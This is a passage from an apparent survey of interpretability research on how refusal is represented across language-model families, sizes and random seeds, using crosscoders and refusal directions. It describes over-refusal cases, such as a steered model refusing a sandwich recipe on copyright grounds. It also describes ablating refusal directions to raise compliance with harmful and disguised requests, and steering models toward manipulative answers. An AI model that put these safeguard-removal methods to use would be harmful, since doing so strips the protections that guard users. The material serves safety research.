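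ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both parts so that $\hat{h}$ stays close to $h$ while few features are active. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature is active on one recognizable kind of text, such as requests for medical advice.

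A crosscoder extends this to two models, A and B, that read the same text. The encoder takes both activations and produces a single set of values $f_j$. The decoder has two vectors for each feature, one per model:

$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + c^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + c^B$$

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), for example, compares the base and fine-tuned versions of a small model whose activations have 960 numbers each. The crosscoder takes in both sets of activations, 1,920 numbers in total, and has 30,720 features.

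Since both models share the value $f_j$, the decoder vectors must show how much each model uses the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare the vectors' lengths with the relative decoder norm:

$$R_j^A = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert}$$

Suppose one feature has the decoder vectors (3, 4) in A and (0, 5) in B. Both have length 5, so $R$ = 5/10 = 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If another feature has (3, 4) in A and (0.1, 0) in B, its $R$ is 5/5.1 = 0.98, so it belongs almost entirely to A.

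The score does not depend on the direction of a feature's vectors. The first feature would still score 0.5 if its vector in B were (−4, 3), at right angles to its vector in A. A feature can therefore count as shared by a base model and its chat version even if post-training rotated its vector far, as it did the refusal direction in OLMo-3.

### Features that only look new

When Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, they found features with almost no decoder vector in the base model and suggested that fine-tuning had created them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features can be artifacts. The original crosscoder keeps most features inactive by adding an L1 penalty to the training loss:

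$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways. In complete shrinkage, a feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, and the penalty cuts its base decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature with value 1 contributes a vector of length 1.5 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation. With $\lambda$ = 1 and squared error as the measure of fit, the loss is smallest when each decoder vector is 0.5 shorter than the true contribution, which leaves lengths of 1 and 0. The chat model's share should be 1.5/2 = 0.75, but the learned lengths give 1.

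In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into separate features for the two models. Suppose the concept has a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature with value 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the crosscoder's penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with value 1, also add 2 in total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

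To detect both problems, they developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A feature with a ratio $\nu$ near 0 is specific to the chat model, and one with a ratio near 1 is equally present in both models. Minder and colleagues computed the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Decoupled features show up in the reconstructed part, and shrunken features show up in the missed part.

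They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize long decoder vectors, so nothing forces them to shrink. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places, which discourages decoupling.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with an L1 penalty and with BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 features looked chat-only, but most failed the latent scaling test. BatchTopK produced fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed. Later work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses BatchTopK to avoid these artifacts.

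### Refusal features in the chat model

Several of the chat-only features that remained concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and was strongly active after a hostile remark about French people but inactive after a question about building a bomb. Others respond to refusals, to false statements by the user, or to questions about the model's own feelings. This variety fits the evidence from other Gemma models that different kinds of refusal have partly different directions.

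A causal test showed that chat-specific features matter for behavior. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most lopsided decoder vectors and split them in half. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. But the test added over a thousand features at a time, so it doesn't show how much the refusal features contributed.

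Post-training may not have created these features. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, and copying the chat model's activations at only those tokens closed at least as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the features did. Gathering information at such tokens is of little use to a base model. If the model learned to recognize harm in pretraining, and post-training only taught it to carry that signal to the template tokens, the feature there could still look new.

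Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds that fine-tuning can rotate a feature, which may also make it look new. It recommends treating every model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis, even with BatchTopK. The refusal features in Gemma could therefore reflect either a mechanism that post-training built or a signal from the base model that it moved.

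### Comparing separately trained models

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. A crosscoder suits this task because each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models don't need to share coordinates or have activations of the same size. They compared Llama-3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with a Qwen3 8B model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model.

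Different tokenizers complicate the comparison, since one may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each stretch. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat conversations.

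The matching procedure skips special tokens, including the markers in chat templates, which is a serious gap for studying refusal. Arditi and colleagues extracted refusal directions at template tokens, and many of Gemma's chat-only features are active there. The method would not detect even large differences between two families in what they compute just before answering.

An ordinary crosscoder also favors shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, they reserved 5% (about 6,550) for each model and left the other 90% for both. A feature reserved for Llama has no decoder vector for Qwen. On synthetic data where the exclusive concepts were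 known, this design recovered more of them than two alternatives did, but usually with more false positives.

The division fixes the relative decoder norm in advance, so a value of 1 isn't evidence that a reserved feature is exclusive to one model. The design also can't measure how much two models differ, because the researchers choose the number of exclusive features before training.

### The exclusivity score

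As an independent check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder. They used it to map a feature's decoder vector from the first model to the second, then steered each model with its own version of the vector. Both models answered three open questions, such as "What's on your mind?", at several steering strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

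One Llama feature made the model talk about floating islands, while its mapped version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the pair scored 1 for similarity and 5 for exclusivity. Another feature drew both models toward the word "problem" and scored 5 for similarity and 1 for exclusivity.

The reserved features scored 5 more often than the most lopsided features of an ordinary crosscoder did. But a 5 can also mean that the map failed. The Llama features that scored 5 include one for hiking trails and one for severe winter weather, and Qwen's include one for leap years and one for the web framework Django. Both models were trained on text about all of these subjects, so it seems unlikely that only one of them has a usable feature for each.

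### Political narratives and copyright

Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag potentially concerning features, then steered the models to see which ones controlled behavior. The clearest cases all had an exclusivity score of 5:

| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3 8B | Answers resemble propaganda | The model discusses the Tiananmen Square protests, which it normally declines to do |
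| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1 8B | The model asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS 20B | The model raises copyright concerns about harmless requests | The model attempts to reproduce protected text |
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's Qwen3 8B | Answers resemble propaganda | Answers are less censored |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. GPT-OSS had a narrower feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the researchers steered each model on 30 prompts about politics or national character. Each main feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Each was also specific to one country. When the researchers strengthened the American feature and asked Llama to describe Italy, it described the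 United States.

Two of these features control refusals that have little to do with harm in the usual sense. Qwen declines some questions about Chinese history, and GPT-OSS declines to reproduce song lyrics. Most refusal directions come from prompts about violence, crime and similar dangers, so refusals like these could easily go unnoticed. Earlier research led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they did not know about the copyright feature beforehand.

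The evidence for the copyright feature is less clear. Weakening it made GPT-OSS's writing much less coherent, and the supposedly copyrighted text it produced was mostly invented. Some refusals may therefore have disappeared because the model was generally impaired. Strengthening the feature gave more convincing evidence, because it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

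Across three crosscoder training runs with different seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared in Qwen every time, while the American feature and the features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared twice. Llama and Qwen were the same in every run, so this variation comes from the crosscoder alone.

### Safety features that appear on both lists

The named features are a small minority. Claude flagged 351 of Llama's reserved features and 251 of Qwen's as relevant to safety or ideology, and most of them concern ordinary safety topics:

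| Topic | Llama-exclusive | Qwen-exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 141 | 46 |
| Violence and physical harm | 96 | 60 |
| Hacking | 35 | 51 |
| Drugs | 14 | 22 |
| Hate speech | 22 | 14 |

Many topics appear on both models' lists of supposedly exclusive features. Llama and Qwen each have one for attempts to get around safety measures, and they refuse such content in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that these features may be false positives, but also suggest that the models could produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms.

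The crosscoder's design makes the first explanation more likely, although the second would matter a great deal for whether families represent safety differently. The crosscoder reserves thousands of features for each model, and training uses them for whatever helps reconstruct that model's activations. A concept that both models share can therefore end up as two features, one in each reserved set, much as in latent decoupling. Researchers could test this by checking whether the paired features are active on the same tokens.

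Other harm-related features were in the shared part of the dictionary. To test the crosscoder's alignment, the researchers took a direction that made Llama act "evil" and found the ten shared features most similar to it, including ones for sadistic violence, manipulation, fraud and attempts to bypass safety measures. They then built a direction in Qwen from the same ten features' Qwen decoder vectors, and it made Qwen's answers manipulative and predatory. At least some harm-related content is therefore represented in both families in a form that can steer behavior.

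### Data, company policy or network design

The named differences look like products of training data and company policy. Llama and Qwen are transformers with similar designs, and nothing in those designs would favor the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen Square. A company operating under Chinese law, however, has an obvious reason to train its model to avoid the subject. Before GPT-OSS declined to provide lyrics, its written reasoning included a statement that the text was copyrighted and that "according to policy, we must refuse."

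That argument relies on the features' subject matter because the experiment can't identify what caused them. Llama and Qwen differ in both pretraining and post-training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. The second Communist Party feature doesn't establish the cause either, because DeepSeek's model is built on Qwen3 and could have inherited the feature from Qwen's pretraining or acquired it from DeepSeek's data.

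The search also favored differences of this kind, because Claude chose features whose descriptions sounded concerning and the researchers kept those that visibly changed the models' answers. The search could have missed an effect of architecture. If one model computed a harm signal with attention heads and another with MLP blocks, both could still write the same feature into the residual stream by the middle layer, and the crosscoder would classify it as shared. The absence of architectural differences among the named features is therefore only weak evidence that architecture has no effect.

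Researchers also cannot tell whether models differ more between families or between base and chat versions by comparing the number of features found in each case. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders can find large differences between independently trained models but miss subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise report that their design can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

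### A dictionary designed to be shared

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four small base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. They trained it to reconstruct one model's activations from another's feature values. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did.

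They then froze the dictionary's feature choices and fitted only an encoder and decoder for each new model. Qwen3.5 2B, which uses linear attention instead of ordinary attention in three-quarters of its blocks, reached 97% of the result it got with its own dictionary. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B did as well as it did with its own dictionary, even though the shared features were learned only from base models.

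This result supports convergence for common features of text more than for safety behavior, where architecture or post-training could still add something new. Ognev and colleagues didn't test refusal, and their text was educational web pages, where features for refusing a request would seldom be active. A few missing refusal features would also hardly change the total. The shared features had only partly similar effects, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models on a measure of how each feature influences a model's output.

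Their method favors shared features, while Jiralerspong and Bricken's reserves space for features found in only one model, and each found many features of the kind it was designed to favor. The results are compatible, because models can share most of their features and still differ in a few that control what they refuse.

### Changing the architecture while keeping the data

Training both models on the same data comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories. One was a dense transformer and the other a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with the same number of active parameters per token. Using a crosscoder, they found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific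 to the MoE model.

They conclude that expert routing leads to fewer, more specialized features, but the counts depend on a questionable adjustment. Their first crosscoder labeled many features as shared even though each feature's decoder vectors in the two models were nearly perpendicular. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstated sharing, so they switched to a version that forces some shared features to have the same decoder vector in both models. But separately trained models don't share coordinates, so we would expect nearly perpendicular vectors even if the two models had the same features.

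The counts could also be uneven if one model's activations are typically larger than the other's, since Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's larger activations shifted their scores. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't examine what the features mean, and neither model had any safety training. Giving both models the same refusal training, then including the template tokens in the comparison, would directly test whether architecture changes the features behind refusal.

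## How much varies with model size and with the random seed

Chaudhari and colleagues trained one dense model and one mixture-of-experts model, so their comparison can't show how much two dense models would have differed. Most comparisons described so far have the same limitation, because developers usually train each model once. Many also compare models of different sizes. Before researchers attribute a difference to architecture or training recipe, they need to know how much models differ because of size or chance alone.

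### One direction or several, from small models to large

The basic signals appear in models of very different sizes. Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and harm was readable in Mamba models with as few as 130 million parameters. It is less clear whether size affects how much of refusal depends on a single direction.

The sharpest contrast comes from *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal write-up of experiments on seven small chat models. The author ablated refusal directions from different layers, one at a time, and recorded the highest compliance with harmful requests that any single ablation produced.

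| Model | Highest compliance after ablating one direction |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | about 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 80% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the later layers all had nearly the same refusal direction, although the most effective direction came from layer 9 of 32. In Llama 3.2 1B, the direction changed from layer to layer, and no single direction had much effect. The author concludes that refusal in the 1B and 3B models involves several directions.

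Size alone can't explain this pattern, because Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2B are smaller than Llama 3.2 3B and one direction was enough in both. The combination of small size and Llama's design can't explain it either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* examined the internals of 12 chat models, each with 1 billion parameters and the same kind of transformer block as Llama. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the average share of plainly harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 26% to 94%.

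The low scores for the small Llama models may also reflect poor estimates of the direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, one way of estimating a direction gave results that differed by 47 points between random seeds. Ablating several directions together also left some of the small Llama models' safety behavior in place. The write-up therefore shows that one direction was not enough in these models, but not where the rest of their refusal comes from.

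Within Qwen2.5, the trend seems to be the opposite, since larger models supported refusal cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. As the cone's dimension grew, more of the sampled directions failed to control refusal, and this happened at lower dimensions in the smaller models. The two results are compatible, since any one direction in a cone is enough to control refusal, while no single direction was enough in Llama 3.2 1B. But they don't support a general rule that refusal becomes simpler, or more complex, as models grow.

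Larger models can also lack a single controlling direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating the direction computed at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals in GPT-OSS 20B. Ablating a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning removed 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. Marbut and colleagues had more success in the same model with directions from single experts, so the result depends partly on the method. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a probe using the whole activation predicted refusal better than the best single direction at every size of Qwen2.5 tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

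In several comparisons, model family mattered more than size. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Qwen 7B resembled Qwen 1.8B more than it resembled the Llama and Gemma models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measured how much a model's activations improve predictions of whether a factual answer will be correct, compared with using the question's wording alone. The improvement differed by less than 2 percentage points between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, but for Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as for Qwen3 1.7B, depending on the dataset. However, this measure concerns knowledge rather than safety.

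Model size had no consistent effect on the wording of refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often refusals contained features such as apologies and appeals to ethics. These frequencies differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between Llama 8B and 70B, but by 8.7 between Qwen3 8B and 32B. Qwen3 32B apologized in 61% of its refusals, compared with 14% for Qwen3 8B.

### Sizes in a family rarely share a recipe

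Models of different sizes in the same family can also differ in how much text they trained on, which text, and whether they learned from a larger model. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them partly to match the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B to imitate a larger model, but trained the 27B version to predict the next token in ordinary text.

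Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could make models of different sizes look more alike, because the small model may copy the large one's way of refusing. Cutting a model down could have the opposite effect if it damages the original mechanism and later training builds a different one. Any of these steps could explain the contrast between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the write-up suggests training choices as well as scale as possible causes.

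The evidence on size is therefore thin. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* comes closest to a controlled comparison, using models of 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters with the same data recipe and post-training. But the smaller models trained on less text, and the largest is far smaller than most models people use.

### Changing only the seed

The effect of the random seed is easier to isolate than the effect of model size, because researchers can repeat a training run with a different seed. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes the least compute. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on three recipes with two seeds each. Changing the seed shifted over-refusal on XSTest by up to 8.0 points and harmful answers by up to 2.3 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 1B model on an ordinary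 instruction dataset, and the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers.

Neither study repeated pretraining, which is much more expensive. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chi-Wei Chang and three colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of models that Ai2 had pretrained on 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a source of text and the way Ai2 filtered and mixed it. For each one, Ai2 trained three 1-billion-parameter models with different seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

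Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, SFT followed by DPO, with two seeds each, which produced 150 chat models. The seeds changed only the order of the training examples. Each chat model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests, and a classifier judged which responses were refusals. The researchers then calculated each model's non-refusal rate for each request and correlated these rates between models.

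Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. To correct for this, the researchers computed each model's rates separately from its odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. If the two halves correlate at $h$, the reliability $\rho$ of all 20 answers is

$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

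where $r$ is the raw correlation between models $a$ and $b$. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.90 in both models. The reliability is then 1.8/1.9 = 0.947, and a raw correlation of 0.933 becomes 0.933/0.947 = 0.985.

| What two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

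A new pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Replacing the safety data used in SFT barely changed the drop from a new pretraining run, which also appeared in the models with 150 and 300 million parameters.

Even 0.811 overstates how much two runs agree, because there are some requests that nearly all the models refuse and others that nearly all of them answer. The researchers took a subset of prompts that combined many requests with many disguises, and subtracted the average effect of each request and each disguise. The remaining variation had a correlation of only 0.42 between runs of the same recipe and 0.37 between recipes.

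The classifier often mistook refusals for answers, which could have inflated the agreement between models with near-identical replies. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. Agreement was higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, by 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the classifier's, so classifier errors don't explain most of the gap.

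The small effect of data may not extend to comparisons between companies, because all 25 recipes are general text collections and the models within each comparison had the same post-training. Data had a larger effect for one recipe, which kept only the top 3% of pages ranked by a classifier for educational value. Its models correlated at 0.794 across runs but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes, so unusual data can matter almost as much as a new run.

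### Running the same seed again

The seed itself explains little of the agreement within a run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same code, data, starting weights and data order. The copies still differed, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors.

In test runs from identical weights, the difference was about 2.5 parts per million after one step and about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, the repeated model's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a model trained with a different seed were.

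After post-training, models built on these three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models built on runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models built on the same run. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order did not detectably increase the correlation. Two chat models agree closely because they are built on the same trained network, and repeating that network's training recipe exactly does not reproduce the network.

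### Which requests and how many

The data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed to refuse than on which requests it failed to refuse. A correlation between two models' answer rates across requests ignores how often each model answers overall. If one model answers three requests 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and another answers them 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the correlation is 1 even though the second model's rate is 20 percentage points higher on every request.

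For the average non-refusal rate, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. They also depend on the classifier used as the judge. With a different one, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%.

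The choice of data probably affects how often a model refuses, but comparing only one model per recipe is an unreliable way to measure that effect. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the two recipes ranked in the opposite order from their averages over all six models each.

### What differs inside the models

The main results concern behavior, but an appendix examines the internal representations of 12 models built from three pretraining runs of one data recipe. The average cosine similarity between refusal directions was 0.947 for models with the same base model and −0.021 for models from different runs. Separately trained models represent information in different coordinates, so the near-zero cosine doesn't show that they refuse in different ways.

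Chang and colleagues compared runs by fitting a rotation on paired activations, as Bosco and Srinivasan had done between architectures. Ablating another run's direction had almost no effect without the rotation. With the rotation, it removed refusal about 90% as well on average as ablating the model's own direction, though results varied widely between models.

McCann found that adding an unrotated steering vector from one Pythia model changed the output of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed the output of the model it came from. The two results may differ because adding a vector shifts every activation, while ablating an arbitrary direction removes very little.

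The rotation has the same weakness as Bosco and Srinivasan's, since it was fitted on harmful and harmless instructions. It also relied on the template tokens, which made up about half of the paired activations. Leaving them out lowered the rotated direction's cosine with the directions of models built on one of the runs from between 0.92 and 0.96 to between 0.12 and 0.30. The researchers conclude that a direction can be carried between runs, but they don't conclude that both runs have the same direction.

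Models can also be compared without rotation by projecting each prompt's activation onto the model's own refusal direction. This gives one number per prompt, which can be correlated between models even when their coordinates differ. At the layer and token fixed in advance, these projections correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between models from the same run, but at only 0.42 to 0.67 between models from different runs. Refusal signals for the same requests therefore differed noticeably between runs, even with the same architecture and training data.

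These differences affected behavior. While one model was generating answers, the researchers changed its position along its own refusal direction to match, prompt by prompt, the relative position in a model from another run. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates, the share of the gap that this closed is

$$\frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{same run}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

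With typical values, this is (0.90 − 0.82)/(0.98 − 0.82) = 0.5, and the average over 12 pairs was 0.49. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. One number per prompt therefore accounted for about half of the difference in which requests the runs refused.

The same measurements suggest that the refusal direction may account for more of a model's behavior in larger models. The researchers tested whether, when two runs differ on a prompt, the model with the stronger refusal signal also refuses more often. At the last token, the correlation reached 0.34 in the final layer of the 150-million-parameter models, 0.55 in a late layer of the 300-million-parameter models and 0.63 in the 1-billion-parameter models. But the smallest models failed to refuse 78% of the disguised requests, compared with 49% for the largest, so there was less variation in their behavior to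 explain.

The harm direction also varied by chance. In 71 of 75 runs, the final token of the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation along this direction, but in the other four it explained only 3% to 5%. Each of those four had the same data recipe as two runs that followed the usual pattern. The final token usually mattered so much probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to find the direction ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Researchers who look for harm at the instruction's last token, as Zhao and colleagues did, therefore need prompts with matched endings. Otherwise, a difference between two models could reflect how they represent a question mark rather than how they represent harm.

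### A noise floor for comparisons

These results indicate how much two runs of the same recipe can be expected to differ (the noise floor). A difference between two models is weak evidence that architecture or recipe matters unless it is larger than this.

Refusal rates vary fairly widely even among models trained with the same recipe. A single model's average non-refusal rate typically lay 3.44 points from its recipe's average. Two models from one recipe would then typically differ by 3.44 × √2 ≈ 4.9 points, and if the variation follows a bell curve, about one pair in 20 would differ by more than 9.5. By this standard, a five-point gap between one Llama model and one Qwen model would be unremarkable, as would a correlation of 0.8 between the requests they refuse.

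Chance variation is much smaller among chat models that share a base model, which helps studies of post-training. In Chang and colleagues' models, changing only the order of the post-training examples gave directions with an average cosine of 0.947. Nguyen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.72 between Gemma's SFT and ORPO directions. If Gemma varies about as little as Chang and colleagues' models, 0.72 is too low to be chance, though the difference in training data could still explain it.

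These floors come from 1-billion-parameter models with one architecture, and they may be higher or lower in larger models. Measuring them in larger models would take much more compute. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to repeat one pretraining run, and they cite about 15,000 for a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly the size of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in most studies of refusal.

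## What comparisons between laboratories can and cannot separate

Even when two models differ by more than chance would explain, the size of the difference doesn't show what caused it. Meta, Google, Alibaba and Ai2 make their own choices at every stage of training, so Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo differ in many ways at once.

### What else differs between two released models

The table lists eight factors other than architecture that could affect how a model represents refusal. The token counts are from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the refusal rates are from Reblitz-Richardson.

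| Factor | Example | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Qwen3 8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 7B on 6 trillion | How the model recognizes harm, and whether it has already read chatbot refusals |
| Tokenizer | One model reads "1989" as one token, another as two | How much text the last token of a request covers |
| Chat template | Each family has its own tokens between the request and the reply | The place where researchers usually read the refusal direction |
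| Distillation | Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate a larger model | Whether the model copied another model's way of refusing |
| Refusal policy | Given the same harmful requests, OLMo-3 7B refused 57.5%, Llama 3.1 8B 90% and Qwen2.5 7B all of them | Which requests the model treats as harmful |
| Post-training method | Early Qwen models learned to refuse from example answers, Gemma from preference pairs | Where the refusal direction points |
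| Size | Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 | Which layers correspond |
| Seed | Developers usually release a single training run | Which requests the model refuses |

Architectures also differ in more than one way. Olmo 3 restricts three-quarters of its attention layers to a window of nearby tokens. It also normalizes the output of each block, while Llama and Qwen normalize the input. A difference in how Olmo 3 and Llama represent safety behavior could come from either feature, even if the two models had the same training.

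Four models give only three independent differences, which is too few to estimate the separate effects of eight factors. Adding more models helps only if the factors vary independently, and in released models they often don't. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the safest flagship models in its comparison use expert routing, but concluded that the effect of routing on safety is still unclear. A company that can afford a large model with expert routing may also spend more on safety training.

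### When one measurement behaves differently in two models

A measurement that works in one model family can give a misleading number in another. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) divided OLMo-3's refusal signal into contributions from attention heads, MLP blocks and the input. These contributions should add up to the whole signal, but they added up to 3.05 times that amount.

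The calculation had left out OLMo-3's normalization of each block's output. Including it brought the total to 0.9999 times the signal. The calculation without this step works in Llama and Qwen, so anyone who used it on all three models could have concluded that OLMo-3's components contribute about three times as strongly as they do.

Families also differ in how unevenly their activations vary. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

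$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th of a set of orthogonal directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. If four directions each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

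In texts about moral situations, the ratio was 43 for OLMo-3, 1.5 for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. This affects what counts as strong evidence that a direction lies within the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing the direction with random directions that vary as the model's activations do. In OLMo-3, 95% of the random directions had less than 0.26 of their length within the subspace, compared with 0.36 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen. A share of 0.5 would therefore be unusually high in OLMo-3 but not in Qwen.

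Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread raised the ratios to 94, 89 and 39, respectively. It didn't change the conclusions about OLMo-3, which is some evidence that the correction doesn't introduce spurious results.

### What refusal depends on in four models

Reblitz-Richardson compared four models: OLMo-3, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The comparison found that OLMo-3 refuses based on a narrow signal of harm, while its moral judgments use more moral content. The patching test pairs requests that are worded alike but differ morally. For example, one might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly.

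Let $x$ be the model's activation on one request and $x'$ its activation on the partner. A full patch replaces $x$ with $x'$. A restricted patch copies only the part of the difference that lies along $k$ chosen directions, which the matrix $P_k$ picks out:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + P_k(x' - x), \qquad R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of the restricted patch}}{\text{effect of the full patch}}$$

The chosen directions are those along which moral texts differ most from matched neutral texts. The effect is the change in the model's activation along its refusal direction just before it answers. If the full patch changes that activation by 0.08 and the restricted patch changes it by 0.02, the transfer $R$ is 0.25. Reblitz-Richardson also measured transfer along a second direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

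In OLMo-3, copying more moral content kept increasing the transfer for judgment but not for refusal:

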